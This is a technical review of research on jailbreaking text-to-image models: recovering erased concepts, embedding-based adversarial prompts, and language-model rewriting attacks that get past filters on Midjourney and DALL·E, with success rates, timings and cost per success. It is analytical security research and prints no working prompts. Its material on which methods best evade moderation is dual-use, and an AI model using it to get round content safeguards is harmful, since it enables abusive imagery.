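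Counting failed attacks widens the gap further. With nudity erased by ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded for 51% of pairs, CCE for 85% and SubAttack for 98%. Dividing the time per pair by the success rate gives about 30 minutes of computing per successful pair for UnlearnDiffAtk, 13 seconds for CCE and 56 seconds for SubAttack.

The learning also requires pictures of the subject. Chen and colleagues generated theirs with the original Stable Diffusion. That is fine for a test, but an abuser who could do the same would have no need to attack the erased model.

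SubAttack takes longer than CCE, but its embeddings are easier to reuse on other models. The researchers learned embeddings for nudity on an ESD model and tried them on a model erased with another method, UCE. SubAttack's embeddings succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 18% for CCE's and 23% without any attack. An attacker could therefore run SubAttack once, for 2,551 seconds, and use the embeddings against several erased models.

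Neither kind of embedding works on an ordinary commercial service. The service accepts text, splits it into tokens and looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table. A learned embedding isn't in the table, so no sequence of characters will call it up. The attacker would have to add an entry, which requires control of the model's files or a service that accepts custom embeddings. Rounding the embedding to the nearest real token would give the attacker something to type, but would lose much of what the program had learned. Chen and colleagues say their method gives attackers no new capability against services that accept only text.

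The prompts from P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk don't have this problem, since they consist of ordinary tokens. But each program tailors its prompts to one erased model, so the prompts may not work on a service that runs a different one. When Chen and colleagues tried UnlearnDiffAtk's nudity prompts for ESD on the UCE model, the success rate was 41%, compared with 78% for prompts developed on UCE itself.

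### One attack, several running times

Zhang and colleagues report 26.3 minutes (1,577 seconds) per prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 907 seconds for the same attack. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives about 232 seconds for nudity and, in an appendix, about 140 seconds across three subjects. The longest of these times is about 11 times the shortest.

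Hardware explains some of this. Liu and colleagues used a server with H100s, which are much faster than the A6000 and A40 used in the other two studies. But those two cards are built around the same chip, so the gap between 1,577 and 907 seconds must have another cause.

A bigger factor is probably how each team treats runs that fail. Chen and colleagues timed five UnlearnDiffAtk runs individually. Two of them found a working prompt, after 85 and 384 seconds, and stopped there. The other three used their whole budget of 1,324 to 1,351 seconds and found nothing. These five runs support three quite different averages:

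- about 235 seconds, counting only the successes
- about 900 seconds, counting every run
- about 1,340 seconds, if the program had no early stop and every run used the full budget

The second figure is very close to the 907 seconds in the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues' 1,577 seconds is the time to expect if most runs continued to the end.

Liu and colleagues average the attack time over only the prompts that needed a search and for which the search succeeded. Their 232 seconds for nudity is therefore comparable to the 235 seconds, although such a close match must be partly luck, because their graphics cards were faster. In their charts, a time of zero means that the attack succeeded on fewer than five prompts, so the shortest bar can represent the least successful attack.

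Averaging only the successful runs makes an attack look fast if it solves the easy prompts quickly and never solves the rest. Two of Chen and colleagues' five runs succeeded. Dividing the total time for all five by two gives about 37 minutes per working prompt, nearly ten times the average for the successful runs alone.

The ratio between two attacks' times varies from one paper to another. P4D took 32% longer than UnlearnDiffAtk in Zhang and colleagues' test of harmful content. In Liu and colleagues' tests, P4D took 3% longer for nudity, at 238 seconds, and about 140% longer across the three subjects, at 340 seconds. When the average leaves out failures, each attack's time covers a different set of prompts, so the ratio partly reflects which prompts each attack succeeded on.

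Success rates also vary between studies. With the same 142 nudity prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD 76% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 51% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The ranking of attacks can change too. CCE did far better than UnlearnDiffAtk in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but on Liu and colleagues' nudity prompts it averaged 50% over ten erased models, compared with 64% for UnlearnDiffAtk. This may be because CCE replaces the subject's name with its new word. Chen and colleagues' prompts all name the subject, while Liu and colleagues' prompts often only hint at it.

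Liu and colleagues' own attack, RECALL, took about 65 seconds per prompt by their way of counting. Stable Diffusion can accept a picture along with the text. RECALL leaves the text unchanged and adjusts the picture until the erased model's noise estimates resemble those for a reference picture of the subject. Like UnlearnDiffAtk, it needs white-box access to the erased model but no copy of the original.

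RECALL brought back nudity for 81% of the 142 prompts, averaged over the ten erased models, and did about as well as UnlearnDiffAtk on Van Gogh's style. Its most impressive lead, 97% against 60% on parachutes, is the least convincing because the reference picture already contains a parachute. When given that picture with no text and no optimisation, the erased models produced a parachute 83% of the time. For nudity, the picture alone succeeded only 9% of the time, so the attack itself accounts for most of RECALL's success there.

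The same tests show that a developer who tries only one attack could wrongly conclude that erasure worked. UnlearnDiffAtk restored nudity for 8% of prompts on the erased model that best resisted it, but on the same model CCE restored it for 37% and RECALL for 61%.

### Newer models and brief retraining

Most of this work concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied Flux, a newer family of open models with a different architecture. Flux uses a text encoder called T5, whose representation of a prompt can contain nearly 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's. Searching for one adversarial prompt took more than 20 minutes, even on a data-centre card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

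Older attacks can also fail on Flux because of how T5 represents language. CLIP gives related words similar embeddings, so an attack that moves a prompt towards a forbidden subject is likely to find suitable words nearby. T5's embeddings depend much more on the whole sentence. The researchers found that the words closest to the direction for nudity were obvious synonyms in CLIP but unrelated words in T5. Ring-A-Bell, which relies on such directions, did no better on average than sending the original prompts.

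Jiang and colleagues' alternative, ReFlux, briefly retrains a small part of the erased model. The attacker does this once per subject, and each picture then takes the usual half a minute to generate. As with CCE, that half-minute doesn't include the preparation, which here is the retraining. The attacker must also be able to change the weights, not just read them.

The retraining attack ReFlux produced nudity for 87% of prompts, averaged over seven erased versions of Flux, compared with 26% without an attack. UnlearnDiffAtk, which was designed for Stable Diffusion, averaged 80% in Jiang and colleagues' results, although they write that such attacks perform poorly on Flux. ReFlux's main advantages over UnlearnDiffAtk were speed and picture quality, since UnlearnDiffAtk often produced corrupted images.

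A later test casts doubt on both figures. In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the attacks on six erased versions of Flux, using a stricter judge that counts only explicit nudity. ReFlux averaged 11% and UnlearnDiffAtk 16%, compared with 8% without an attack. Their own retraining method averaged 50%, and it raised the rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 9% to 40%.

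The judge probably isn't the only reason for the low scores. UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 6% on Stable Diffusion, the model it was designed for, which is below the rate with no attack. Tae and colleagues had to adapt some of the attacks to run on both kinds of model, and adapting a rival's method can easily weaken it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the older attacks fail. The rise from 8% to 50% is stronger evidence that retraining works, because both numbers come from the same judge and don't depend on running a competitor's code well.

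Retraining gives weaker evidence than a prompt attack about whether the erased model still contained the subject. Tae and colleagues assume that the attacker also has the original model, and they use it to guide the retraining, so some of what the retraining recovers may be copied from the original. Researchers could check this by giving the same brief retraining to a model that had never seen the subject. If the erased model learned the subject much faster, it must have kept something. Equal learning times would mean that the erasure had worked and the attacker had taught the model the subject again.

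## Attacks prepared on a public text encoder

Users of a commercial service can't compute gradients through its image model or retrain it. But many generators use CLIP or a similar text encoder, so attackers can search for an adversarial prompt on their own copy of the encoder and use the service only once the prompt is ready.

Because the image model works only from the embedding, two prompts with nearly the same embedding should produce similar pictures, even if one is a plain request and the other is gibberish. Most of these attacks compare embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

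cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program looks for a substitute whose similarity to the forbidden request is as close to 1 as possible. Testing a candidate takes one run of the encoder and no image generation.

Preparing an attack on a public text encoder replaces nearly all the queries to the target model with local computing, but makes success less certain. An offline search gets no information about the target's filter, whereas SneakyPrompt learns from each refusal. The target may also use a different encoder.

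### QF-Attack: five extra characters

In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) added a string of up to five characters to the end of a prompt. They contrasted their method, QF-Attack, with an earlier one that needed 10,000 queries to the image generator per attack.

QF-Attack is meant to spoil the picture rather than get past a filter. It makes the altered prompt's embedding as different as possible from the original's, so that the picture no longer shows what the user asked for. Of the three search methods tested, a genetic algorithm worked best. It keeps a population of candidate strings and repeatedly makes new ones by altering the best. It examined about 1,000 candidates per prompt and lowered the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt from 0.277 to 0.203, while five random characters lowered it only to 0.271.

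A targeted version removes one object and leaves the rest of the scene alone. The program compares sentences that mention the object with the same sentences without it, finds which numbers in the embedding change consistently, and attacks only those. Both versions ran on 20 harmless prompts. The target, Stable Diffusion 1.4, used the same encoder as the attacker, so the experiment didn't test whether the attacks transfer to models with a different encoder.

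Other researchers later reversed the objective, moving the prompt towards a forbidden request, and used QF-Attack as a baseline. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* reports that it produced nudity for 6% of prompts on a model erased with ESD, compared with 13% for the unaltered prompts. The test is slightly unfair because QF-Attack was designed to spoil pictures, but its five characters also leave little room to change a prompt's meaning in a chosen direction.

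### Ring-A-Bell: adding a subject to a prompt

Ring-A-Bell also compares pairs of sentences, but it uses the difference to add a subject. Its developers used ChatGPT to write prompts that contained nudity or violence, along with matching versions that didn't. The program averages the differences between their embeddings:

c = average of [f(prompt with the subject) − f(prompt without it)]

Here f is the text encoder. Averaging over many scenes leaves a direction c that represents the subject itself. The program adds a multiple of c to the embedding of an ordinary prompt p, then uses a genetic algorithm to find real tokens p′ whose embedding is close to the result:

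minimise ‖f(p′) − [f(p) + η × c]‖²

The number η sets how strongly the subject should appear. The attacker needs only a text encoder and never contacts the target during the search. The attacker computes c once per subject, which takes very little time, but has to restart the genetic search for every prompt.

The developers tested the finished prompts on models not used in the search, generating one image per prompt. On ESD, 36% of the prompts produced nudity. With three variants of each prompt, at least one variant succeeded for 56% of prompts. Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter cut the single-prompt rate from 36% to 9%. It cut the rate for violence only from 54% to 49%, as expected of a filter that looks for sexual content.

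Commercial services were much harder. Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video company Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all the sexual prompts until a person edited them. The developers counted how many tokens they had to adapt, on average, before a prompt produced the intended content:

| Service | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
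| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.33 | 0 |

For nudity, the edits to the prompts for the first three services involved more tokens than the original prompts contained. An attack that needs this much rewriting is only partly automatic, and the developers didn't report how often the edited prompts worked. The search did contribute something, at least in a single demonstration on DALL·E 2, where the edited Ring-A-Bell prompt succeeded five times out of five and an ordinary prompt with similar edits failed all five times.

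### MMA-Diffusion: imitating a whole request

Ring-A-Bell can add a subject but gives little control over the rest of the picture. In *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SneakyPrompt) tried to reproduce a complete forbidden request. Their program starts with random tokens and replaces them to maximise the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the request's. It uses gradients through the encoder to estimate which replacements would help most, tests a sample of them and keeps the best. It excludes words on a list of sensitive terms. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the image model's.

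The researchers prepared 1,000 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tried them on two other models: Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers each denoising step away from unsafe content, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of four images was unsafe, averaged over three detectors. It also gives the rate for about 1,000 sexual prompts that people had written.

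| Target | MMA-Diffusion | Prompts by people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83% | 61% |
| SLD | 77% | 33% |
| SDXL | 74% | 7% |

The only filter in this test was a word list, so the rates are higher than they would be with an image filter. Still, the drop from 83% to 74% on SDXL is small. Yang and colleagues suggest that encoders trained on similar data learn similar representations. Part of the reason may simply be that SDXL contains the same CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5, alongside a second, larger one.

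They then attacked two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, in late 2023. For each of 30 forbidden requests, they prepared ten adversarial prompts, and six people judged the resulting pictures. At least one of the ten prompts worked for 83% of the requests on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai.

Success varied greatly by subject. On Midjourney, only 22% of the 50 sexual prompts got past the filter, and two (4%) produced a sexual picture, so at most two of the five sexual requests succeeded. Horror and political prompts succeeded much more often, at 41% and 42%. On Leonardo.Ai, the rates were 38% for sexual prompts and at least 73% for horror, gore, racism and politics. Every prompt for a famous person got past both filters, but only about half produced the right person, because the program had excluded the names. Prompts meant to produce Joe Biden often produced Barack Obama.

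MMA-Diffusion also includes an attack on image editing, in which a user uploads a picture along with a prompt. The attack makes invisible changes to the picture that stop the safety filter from recognising the edited result. It needs gradients through both the image model and the filter, so the attacker must have full copies of both. With four images per attempt, it beat Stable Diffusion's built-in filter 89% of the time, but the same pictures got past two filters it hadn't been prepared against only 31% and 20% of the time. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a competing attack, notes that the image attack relies on inside knowledge of the filter and lists it as unable to bypass a safety checker. That assessment is too harsh when the attacker can download the filter, though it is more accurate for filters that companies keep private.

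### How long the searches take

Two later studies timed these attacks and got very different results. The table gives the time per prompt reported in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2024) and *Antelope* (Zhao, Chen and Gao, 2024). The times in the second column are for nudity prompts on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card.

| Attack | Ma and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
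|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack, genetic search | 55 minutes | 30 seconds |
| SneakyPrompt, learned search | 59 minutes | 105 seconds |
| Ring-A-Bell | 63 minutes | – |
| MMA-Diffusion | – | 31 minutes |

The two reported times for QF-Attack differ by a factor of about 110. The 30 seconds is more believable for the original search, because a modern graphics card can encode 1,000 short prompts in seconds. Ma and colleagues also report 29 minutes for a baseline that picks characters at random, which should take almost no time, so their timings probably include generating and checking pictures over many attempts. Ring-A-Bell's 63 minutes is plausible even without those steps, since its genetic search can examine about 600,000 candidates per prompt, or 160 per second.

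Counting only queries understates the cost of the "ten-query" attack on Midjourney, because MMA-Diffusion takes about half an hour on an A100 to prepare each prompt. Preparing ten prompts for one request would take about five hours, or about $10 at a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, before the first query is sent. Two of MMA-Diffusion's 50 prompts for sexual content succeeded on Midjourney, which is about 13 hours of computing per success. SneakyPrompt's estimated 43 queries per success on DALL·E 2 would be much faster, but more visible to OpenAI.

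An attacker can get more use from the same preparation by trying each prompt on several services. This helps only if the prompts transfer and no filter flags them as unusual.

### Unreadable prompts

The searches choose tokens for their effect on an embedding, with no requirement that they form a sentence. The results tend to be a jumble of word fragments and symbols. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AdvI2I*, tested how well four simple filters could catch them:

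- A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is, and blocks anything too improbable.
- A keyword filter looks for words on a list.
- A language-model filter asks a model to spot both forbidden content and nonsense.
- An embedding filter blocks prompts that lie close to forbidden concepts and far from safe ones.

The table gives the attack success rate with no filter and with each of the four filters. The last column is for a variant of MMA-Diffusion from which the researchers had removed all sexual keywords.

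| Filter | QF-Attack | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | MMA, no keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 48% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 28% | 6% | 6% | 34% |
| Keyword | 28% | 46% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| Language model | 20% | 14% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Embedding | 22% | 30% | 16% | 10% | 34% |

The attacks with the highest success rates without a filter did worst with one. MMA-Diffusion's success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%, and Ring-A-Bell's from 98% to between 4% and 16%. SneakyPrompt's rate was much lower to begin with but fell less with most of the filters, probably because the attack replaces only part of a readable prompt.

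The keyword results are surprising, because MMA-Diffusion is supposed to exclude sensitive words. Either the filter had a longer list than the attack, or Zeng and colleagues ran the attack without its exclusion list. Removing the keywords got the prompts past the word list, but the success rate without a filter dropped from 100% to 64%, so much of the original success depended on saying more or less openly what the attacker wanted. The language-model filter caught nearly all of these keyword-free prompts, which were still nonsense.

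These results probably come from only 50 prompts per attack, since all the percentages are even numbers. The paper's own attack alters images instead of text, which gives its authors a reason to emphasise the weakness of text attacks. The older programs also were not designed to evade these particular filters. An attacker could add a penalty for improbable text to the search, but the search would then take longer or find a poorer match. People often type strings of keywords instead of sentences, and a strict perplexity filter would block some of these prompts.

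A service that places a chat model in front of its image generator may block such prompts without a dedicated filter. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o directly rejected requests with unclear wording.

### Later attempts at less conspicuous prompts

Ma and colleagues' attack, JPA, avoids the manual editing that Ring-A-Bell needed. It produced nudity for 67% of prompts on ESD, compared with 53% for Ring-A-Bell, and took 6.7 minutes per prompt, timed by the same generous method. For DALL·E 2, Midjourney and two other generators, the researchers show examples of successful pictures rather than success rates. JPA's prompts aren't very readable either, since the researchers say the added tokens typically look like noise. They also found that JPA worked less well when it started from entirely safe prompts.

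Zhao and colleagues designed Antelope for speed as well as concealment. It took 56 seconds per prompt, compared with 31 minutes for MMA-Diffusion on the same card. With five images per prompt, it produced nudity for 82% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 71% for MMA-Diffusion. On ESD, the rates were 13% for Antelope and 15% for MMA-Diffusion. The researchers demonstrated some successes on Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai but acknowledged that the success rate on unfamiliar online models was "relatively low".

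### Do the prompts still transfer?

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from models that contain CLIP. Newer generators often use other encoders, and an attacker may not know which one a company has chosen.

Ma and colleagues tested JPA with prompts prepared on T5 and BERT, two language encoders that had never been trained on images. The attack succeeded 67% of the time with CLIP, 49% with T5 and 41% with BERT. They conclude that it works with arbitrary encoders. However, the CLIP figure matches their result for ESD, where random characters succeeded 38% of the time. If the tests were comparable, searching with BERT added only about 3 points over random characters, and searching with T5 added about 11.

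Flux combines CLIP with T5, so it offers a test in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues saw no average gain from Ring-A-Bell on Flux in 2025, but Tae and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2026. Tae and colleagues prepared Ring-A-Bell prompts entirely on Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder and tried them on six erased versions of each model. The averages below come from their results.

| Subject | Flux, no attack | Flux, Ring-A-Bell | SD 1.4, no attack | SD 1.4, Ring-A-Bell |
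|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit nudity | 8% | 20% | 9% | 13% |
| Violence | 21% | 24% | 39% | 41% |

The nudity prompts helped more on Flux than on the model whose encoder they were prepared for. The gains for violence were negligible on both. The prompts for Picasso's style, which the researchers tested on three erased versions, transferred best, with a rise from 11% to 57% on Flux.

If a close match between encoders were essential, the nudity prompts should have done worse on Flux. They may have worked because CLIP is still part of Flux, or because Ring-A-Bell's prompts contain recognisable words. In Zeng and colleagues' test, a plain keyword filter cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 98% to 4%, so nearly every prompt that worked must have included a listed word or something close to it. T5 can process such words as well as CLIP can, even if the two encoders represent them differently.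 An erased model has no filter to block these words, but a commercial service usually does, so success on erased versions of Flux is weak evidence that the same prompts would work on a service with a similar encoder.

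## Language models that rewrite blocked prompts

People who want to get a request past a filter usually reword it in ordinary language. Early automated attacks couldn't do that, so they searched through tokens and mostly produced text that looked like noise. A large language model can reword a request in seconds. Because it works from the request's meaning, the attacker doesn't need gradients or a copy of the target's encoder, and one pass can replace hundreds of search steps.

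Prompts rewritten by language models also read like something a person might type. *Reason2Attack* measured this with perplexity, a score some filters use to catch improbable text. Ring-A-Bell's prompts averaged about 17,000, MMA-Diffusion's about 14,500 and SneakyPrompt's about 1,000. Prompts from three attacks that use language models averaged between 61 and 155. Unaltered requests for sexual and violent pictures averaged 75, so a perplexity filter strict enough to block the rewritten prompts would also block many ordinary ones.

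A fluent prompt can still fail if the filter detects the underlying request or if the rewording changes that request so much that the resulting picture is harmless. Attackers can accept these failures, train the language model in advance to avoid them, or have it try again after each one. This choice largely determines how much the attack costs and when the attacker has to spend the money.

### A single rewrite

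*Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* describes PGJ, an attack that has a general language model reword the request once. The attack needs no preparation and doesn't contact the image generator until the prompt is finished. In *MPDA*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured its time at 5.2 seconds per prompt.

PGJ is fast because it doesn't check whether its prompts work, so its results depend heavily on the filter. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SubAttack, tested PGJ's prompts on six text filters in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*. The prompts got past a word list 86.5% of the time and GPT-4.1, acting as a filter, 62.5% of the time. They got past ShieldLM, a language model trained for moderation, 20.5% of the time and a small public text classifier 10% of the time.

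*Reason2Attack* tested PGJ and SneakyPrompt against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a text filter and an image filter. PGJ produced a forbidden picture for 13% of prompts. SneakyPrompt did so for 52% but needed more than 20 queries per prompt.

### Training the model in advance

PromptTune does most of its work during training. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 66,000 requests for sexual pictures. They had a 7-billion-parameter language model reword each request twice, then sent both versions to a guarded image generator. If at least one version produced a picture that matched the request, the training made the language model more likely to write the better version and less likely to write the other. After training, the model rewrites a new request in one pass.

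The table shows how many prompts got past three filters, averaged over three sets of 100 test prompts.

| Filter | Original prompts | Rewritten, no training | Rewritten after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 29% | 84% | 99% |
| Text classifier | 13% | 25% | 75% |
| Image classifier | 36% | 69% | 76% |

An untrained language model was already good at avoiding words on a blocklist. Training helped most against the text classifier, where it tripled the bypass rate. Ring-A-Bell never got past this classifier, and MMA-Diffusion got past it about 3% of the time.

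These are bypass rates, and many of the pictures may have been harmless. The prompts that faced the text classifier had a bypass rate of 75%, but their average score from MHSC, a program that detects unsafe images, was only 8%. The 8% is probably too low, because Peng and colleagues found that MHSC under-detects sexual content, but the gap is still large.

Training also helped very little against MACE, raising the average CLIP similarity between picture and request only from 0.234 to 0.240. MACE erases concepts from the image model instead of refusing prompts, so there are no refusals for a reworded prompt to evade.

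The attack that Jiang and colleagues call query-free needs no queries to write new prompts once its model is trained, but the training involved 132,000 rewrites. At the 3.6 seconds they measured for one rewrite, a single graphics card producing them one at a time would need five and a half days, plus time to generate pictures and train the model. A commercial service that charged 10 cents per attempt would charge $13,200 for the same work, and would very likely close the account after so many forbidden requests. The researchers avoided both problems by running the generator themselves.

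A smaller training set may be enough. For violent content, a model trained on 3,000 prompts got past the text classifier 73% of the time, compared with 24% for the original prompts. Generating the rewrites for that training set would take about six hours at the same speed.

The attacker can also ask the trained model for several versions of the same request. In one test against the text classifier, the bypass rate was 71% with one version, 83% with two, 92% with four and 98% with ten. The model can write ten versions in about half a minute, but the attacker has to submit them to find out which ones work.

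Trained models can also improve older attacks. When SneakyPrompt started its search from PromptTune's output instead of the original request, its mean number of queries against the text classifier fell from 7.6 to 3.1, and its bypass rate rose from 62% to 97%.

*Reason2Attack* also does most of its learning in advance. Its developers first trained a language model on 400 worked examples. They then had it attack a guarded generator with reworded versions of 2,490 requests, rewarding it for getting past the filters and for producing a picture that matched the request. The model learns from refusals only during this training. For a new request, it writes up to six prompts without using the results of earlier ones.

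On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two filters, the trained model succeeded on 90% of requests and needed 2.5 queries on average. It succeeded on about 60% with one query. Without the training, the same language model succeeded on 49%, even with six tries. Each query was for four images, so 2.5 queries produced up to ten.

The worked examples added little. A model trained without them, only by practising on the generator, reached 87%. Feedback from a guarded generator therefore seems to be the important part of the training, and anyone who can run an open model with public filters can get this feedback without contacting a company.

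The developers then sent the finished prompts to two commercial services that they had not used in the training. The table compares these prompts with the original requests.

| Service | Content | Original requests | *Reason2Attack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Sexual | 1% | 61% |
| DALL·E 3 | Violent | 16% | 74% |
| Midjourney | Sexual | 27% | 55% |
| Midjourney | Violent | 72% | 73% |

The attack made a large difference on DALL·E 3 but little on Midjourney. It had a 73% success rate on Midjourney, where plain requests for violent pictures, made without the specially trained model, succeeded almost as often.

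### Learning from each refusal

Other attacks need little or no advance training but do more work on each prompt. In MPDA, developed by Peng and colleagues, a language model rewrites the request and a moderation model on the attacker's side checks the new prompt. If the prompt passes, the image generator makes a picture, and another model describes how the picture differs from the request. The language model uses both kinds of feedback in its next attempt. MPDA needed 3.8 rounds on average, with a limit of ten.

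MPDA works with generators that accept a picture along with the text, so it must generate an extra picture for each request. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the cost on services that charge per image. On Midjourney, the extra picture raised the bypass rate from 43% to 83% for sexual content, but only from 82% to 92% for violent content.

OptJail, from Chen and colleagues, works in a similar way but allows up to 50 queries. They developed its prompts against open models, with ShieldLM-7B as the text filter, InternVL2-2B as the image filter and FLUX.1-schnell as the generator. The 200 test requests were mostly sexual. The attack succeeded for 63% of the requests with a limit of 5 queries, 78% with 10 and 99% with 50.

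The first 5 queries therefore solved 126 requests, the next 5 solved 30, and the last 40 solved 42. Part of this slowdown is inevitable, because fewer unsolved requests remain. To separate that effect from the difficulty of the requests, suppose that each query within a stage has the same chance h of solving a request that is still unsolved. If the unsolved share falls from u₁ to u₂ over n queries, then

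h = 1 − (u₂/u₁)^(1/n)

This gives a success rate of about 18% per query for the first 5 queries, 10% for the next 5 and 7% for the last 40. The remaining requests are harder, but further queries still get some of them through. Suspending users after 10 refusals would stop about a fifth of these attacks, if the attacks learned from the service itself.

The 99% figure matches OptJail's bypass rate for the text filter alone. The image filter let through 75.5%, so about three-quarters of the prompts got past both. Chen and colleagues measured only how closely each picture matched the request and didn't have a judge decide whether it was forbidden, so even 75% may overstate the share of attacks that produced what the attacker wanted.

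Most of OptJail's advantage comes from the reasons ShieldLM gives for its refusals. A single rewrite got past ShieldLM 29.5% of the time. Repeated rewriting without feedback raised this to 47%, with an average of 22.4 queries. When the language model was given the reasons, the rate rose to 91.5% and the average fell to 14.5 queries. Adding feedback on the pictures and on earlier failures raised the rate to 99% and cut the average to 8.5 queries.

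Refusing without an explanation may not slow the attack, because the attacker can get explanations from a filter on their own computer. The prompts developed against ShieldLM got past GPT-4.1 97% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 83.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues also sent them to DALL·E 3 without further changes, and 84% produced a picture.

The small public text classifier resisted much better than the other filters. It blocked 69% of OptJail's prompts, and developing the prompts against it directly didn't help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the classifier being too strict, since it also flagged 68.9% of a set of harmless literary or indirect descriptions. Another reason may be that the classifier doesn't explain its output. PromptTune and *Reason2Attack* learn from many examples instead of explanations. PromptTune's prompts got past the same classifier about 75% of the time, and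 *Reason2Attack* succeeded for 90% of requests even though it also had to get past an image filter. The comparison is loose because the test prompts differed, but it suggests that a loop that relies on explanations is weak against a filter that provides none.

### Time and money per success

Peng and colleagues timed four attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using Nvidia A6000 graphics cards. The model had no filter, so SneakyPrompt met no refusals and might well take longer against a real service. The researchers then sent the resulting prompts to Midjourney.

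The table combines the two experiments. The success rate is the share of prompts that got past Midjourney's filters multiplied by the share of those that an automated judge classified as unsafe.

| Attack | Seconds per prompt | Success, violent | Seconds per success | Success, sexual | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGJ | 5 | 41% | 13 | 16% | 33 |
| MPDA | 129 | 68% | 190 | 61% | 212 |
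| SneakyPrompt | 179 | 32% | 559 | 10% | 1,871 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 628 | 20% | 3,221 | 5% | 13,954 |

The rates for sexual content are generous, because the judge counted pictures that were merely suggestive.

PGJ needs by far the least computing per success. MPDA takes about 25 times as long per prompt, so even if it always succeeded, it would match PGJ only if PGJ's success rate fell to about 4%.

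PGJ isn't always the cheapest method when the attacker has to pay for pictures. Suppose computing costs $2 an hour, each submission costs 10 cents, and MPDA needs two submissions per prompt because of its extra picture. A violent picture then costs about 25 cents with PGJ and 40 cents with MPDA, while a sexual picture costs about 65 cents with PGJ and 45 cents with MPDA. PGJ's rewrites cost almost nothing, but five out of six of its sexual prompts fail, and the attacker pays for each failure.

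Average cost per success is also a suitable measure only if the attacker doesn't mind which requests succeed. If PGJ fails on the one picture an attacker wants, its successes on other requests don't help, and a method that keeps trying would probably be more useful.

PromptTune wasn't in this comparison, but its average computing time per prompt depends on how many people use the trained model and how often. If the preparation took only the five and a half days of rewriting, PromptTune's total computing time would fall below MPDA's after about 3,800 prompts. With the 3,000-prompt training set, the figure would be about 170. Both figures are rough because they leave out the rest of the training and the time saved by processing many prompts at once. Anyone given a copy of the trained model could skip this preparation. Jiang and colleagues have published their code but plan to restrict access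 to the trained model and its training data.

Times for the same attack again vary between studies. MMA-Diffusion took about 10 minutes per prompt in Peng and colleagues' test, 22 minutes in Jiang and colleagues' and 31 minutes in the earlier comparison with Antelope. The two kinds of attack differ by much more than this. A single rewrite took 3.6 seconds in one study and 5.2 seconds in the other, while the searches on a text encoder took at least ten minutes in both.

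### A test by outsiders

The developers of a competing attack ran all of these comparisons. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues, who had no attack of their own to promote, tested five existing attacks on the same 400 requests. The requests covered eight kinds of forbidden content, including sex, violence, hate, disinformation and illegal activities. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, a separate classifier checked the pictures, and GPT-4o judged whether the pictures that got through were harmful.

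They had good reason to choose the requests carefully. Many studies use I2P, a set of supposedly unsafe prompts, but people who relabelled it judged 36% of the prompts to be safe or irrelevant. An attack can easily get such prompts past a filter because there was no reason to block them.

The table gives averages over seven image generators. DACA is an older attack that, like PGJ, rewrites prompts with a language model.

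| Attack | Passed both filters | Judged harmful | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| DACA | 55.7% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| PGJ | 50.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The two attacks that use language models have by far the highest bypass rates. SneakyPrompt has the highest success rate, and PGJ falls to fourth on that measure. About half of PGJ's prompts got through, but more than nine in ten of those produced nothing the judge considered harmful. The language model had mostly got past the filter by removing what made the request forbidden.

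For SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the bypass rate equals the success rate on all seven generators. This would mean that every picture that got through was harmful, which is hard to believe because these attacks often lose the meaning of the request. Jin and colleagues may have counted bypasses differently for these attacks, so the success rates are a safer basis for comparison.

According to the *JailbreakDiffBench* supplement, five people voted on each picture, but a success counted as confirmed only if GPT-4o had already classified the picture as harmful. The human check could therefore remove GPT-4o's false alarms but couldn't add harmful pictures it had missed.

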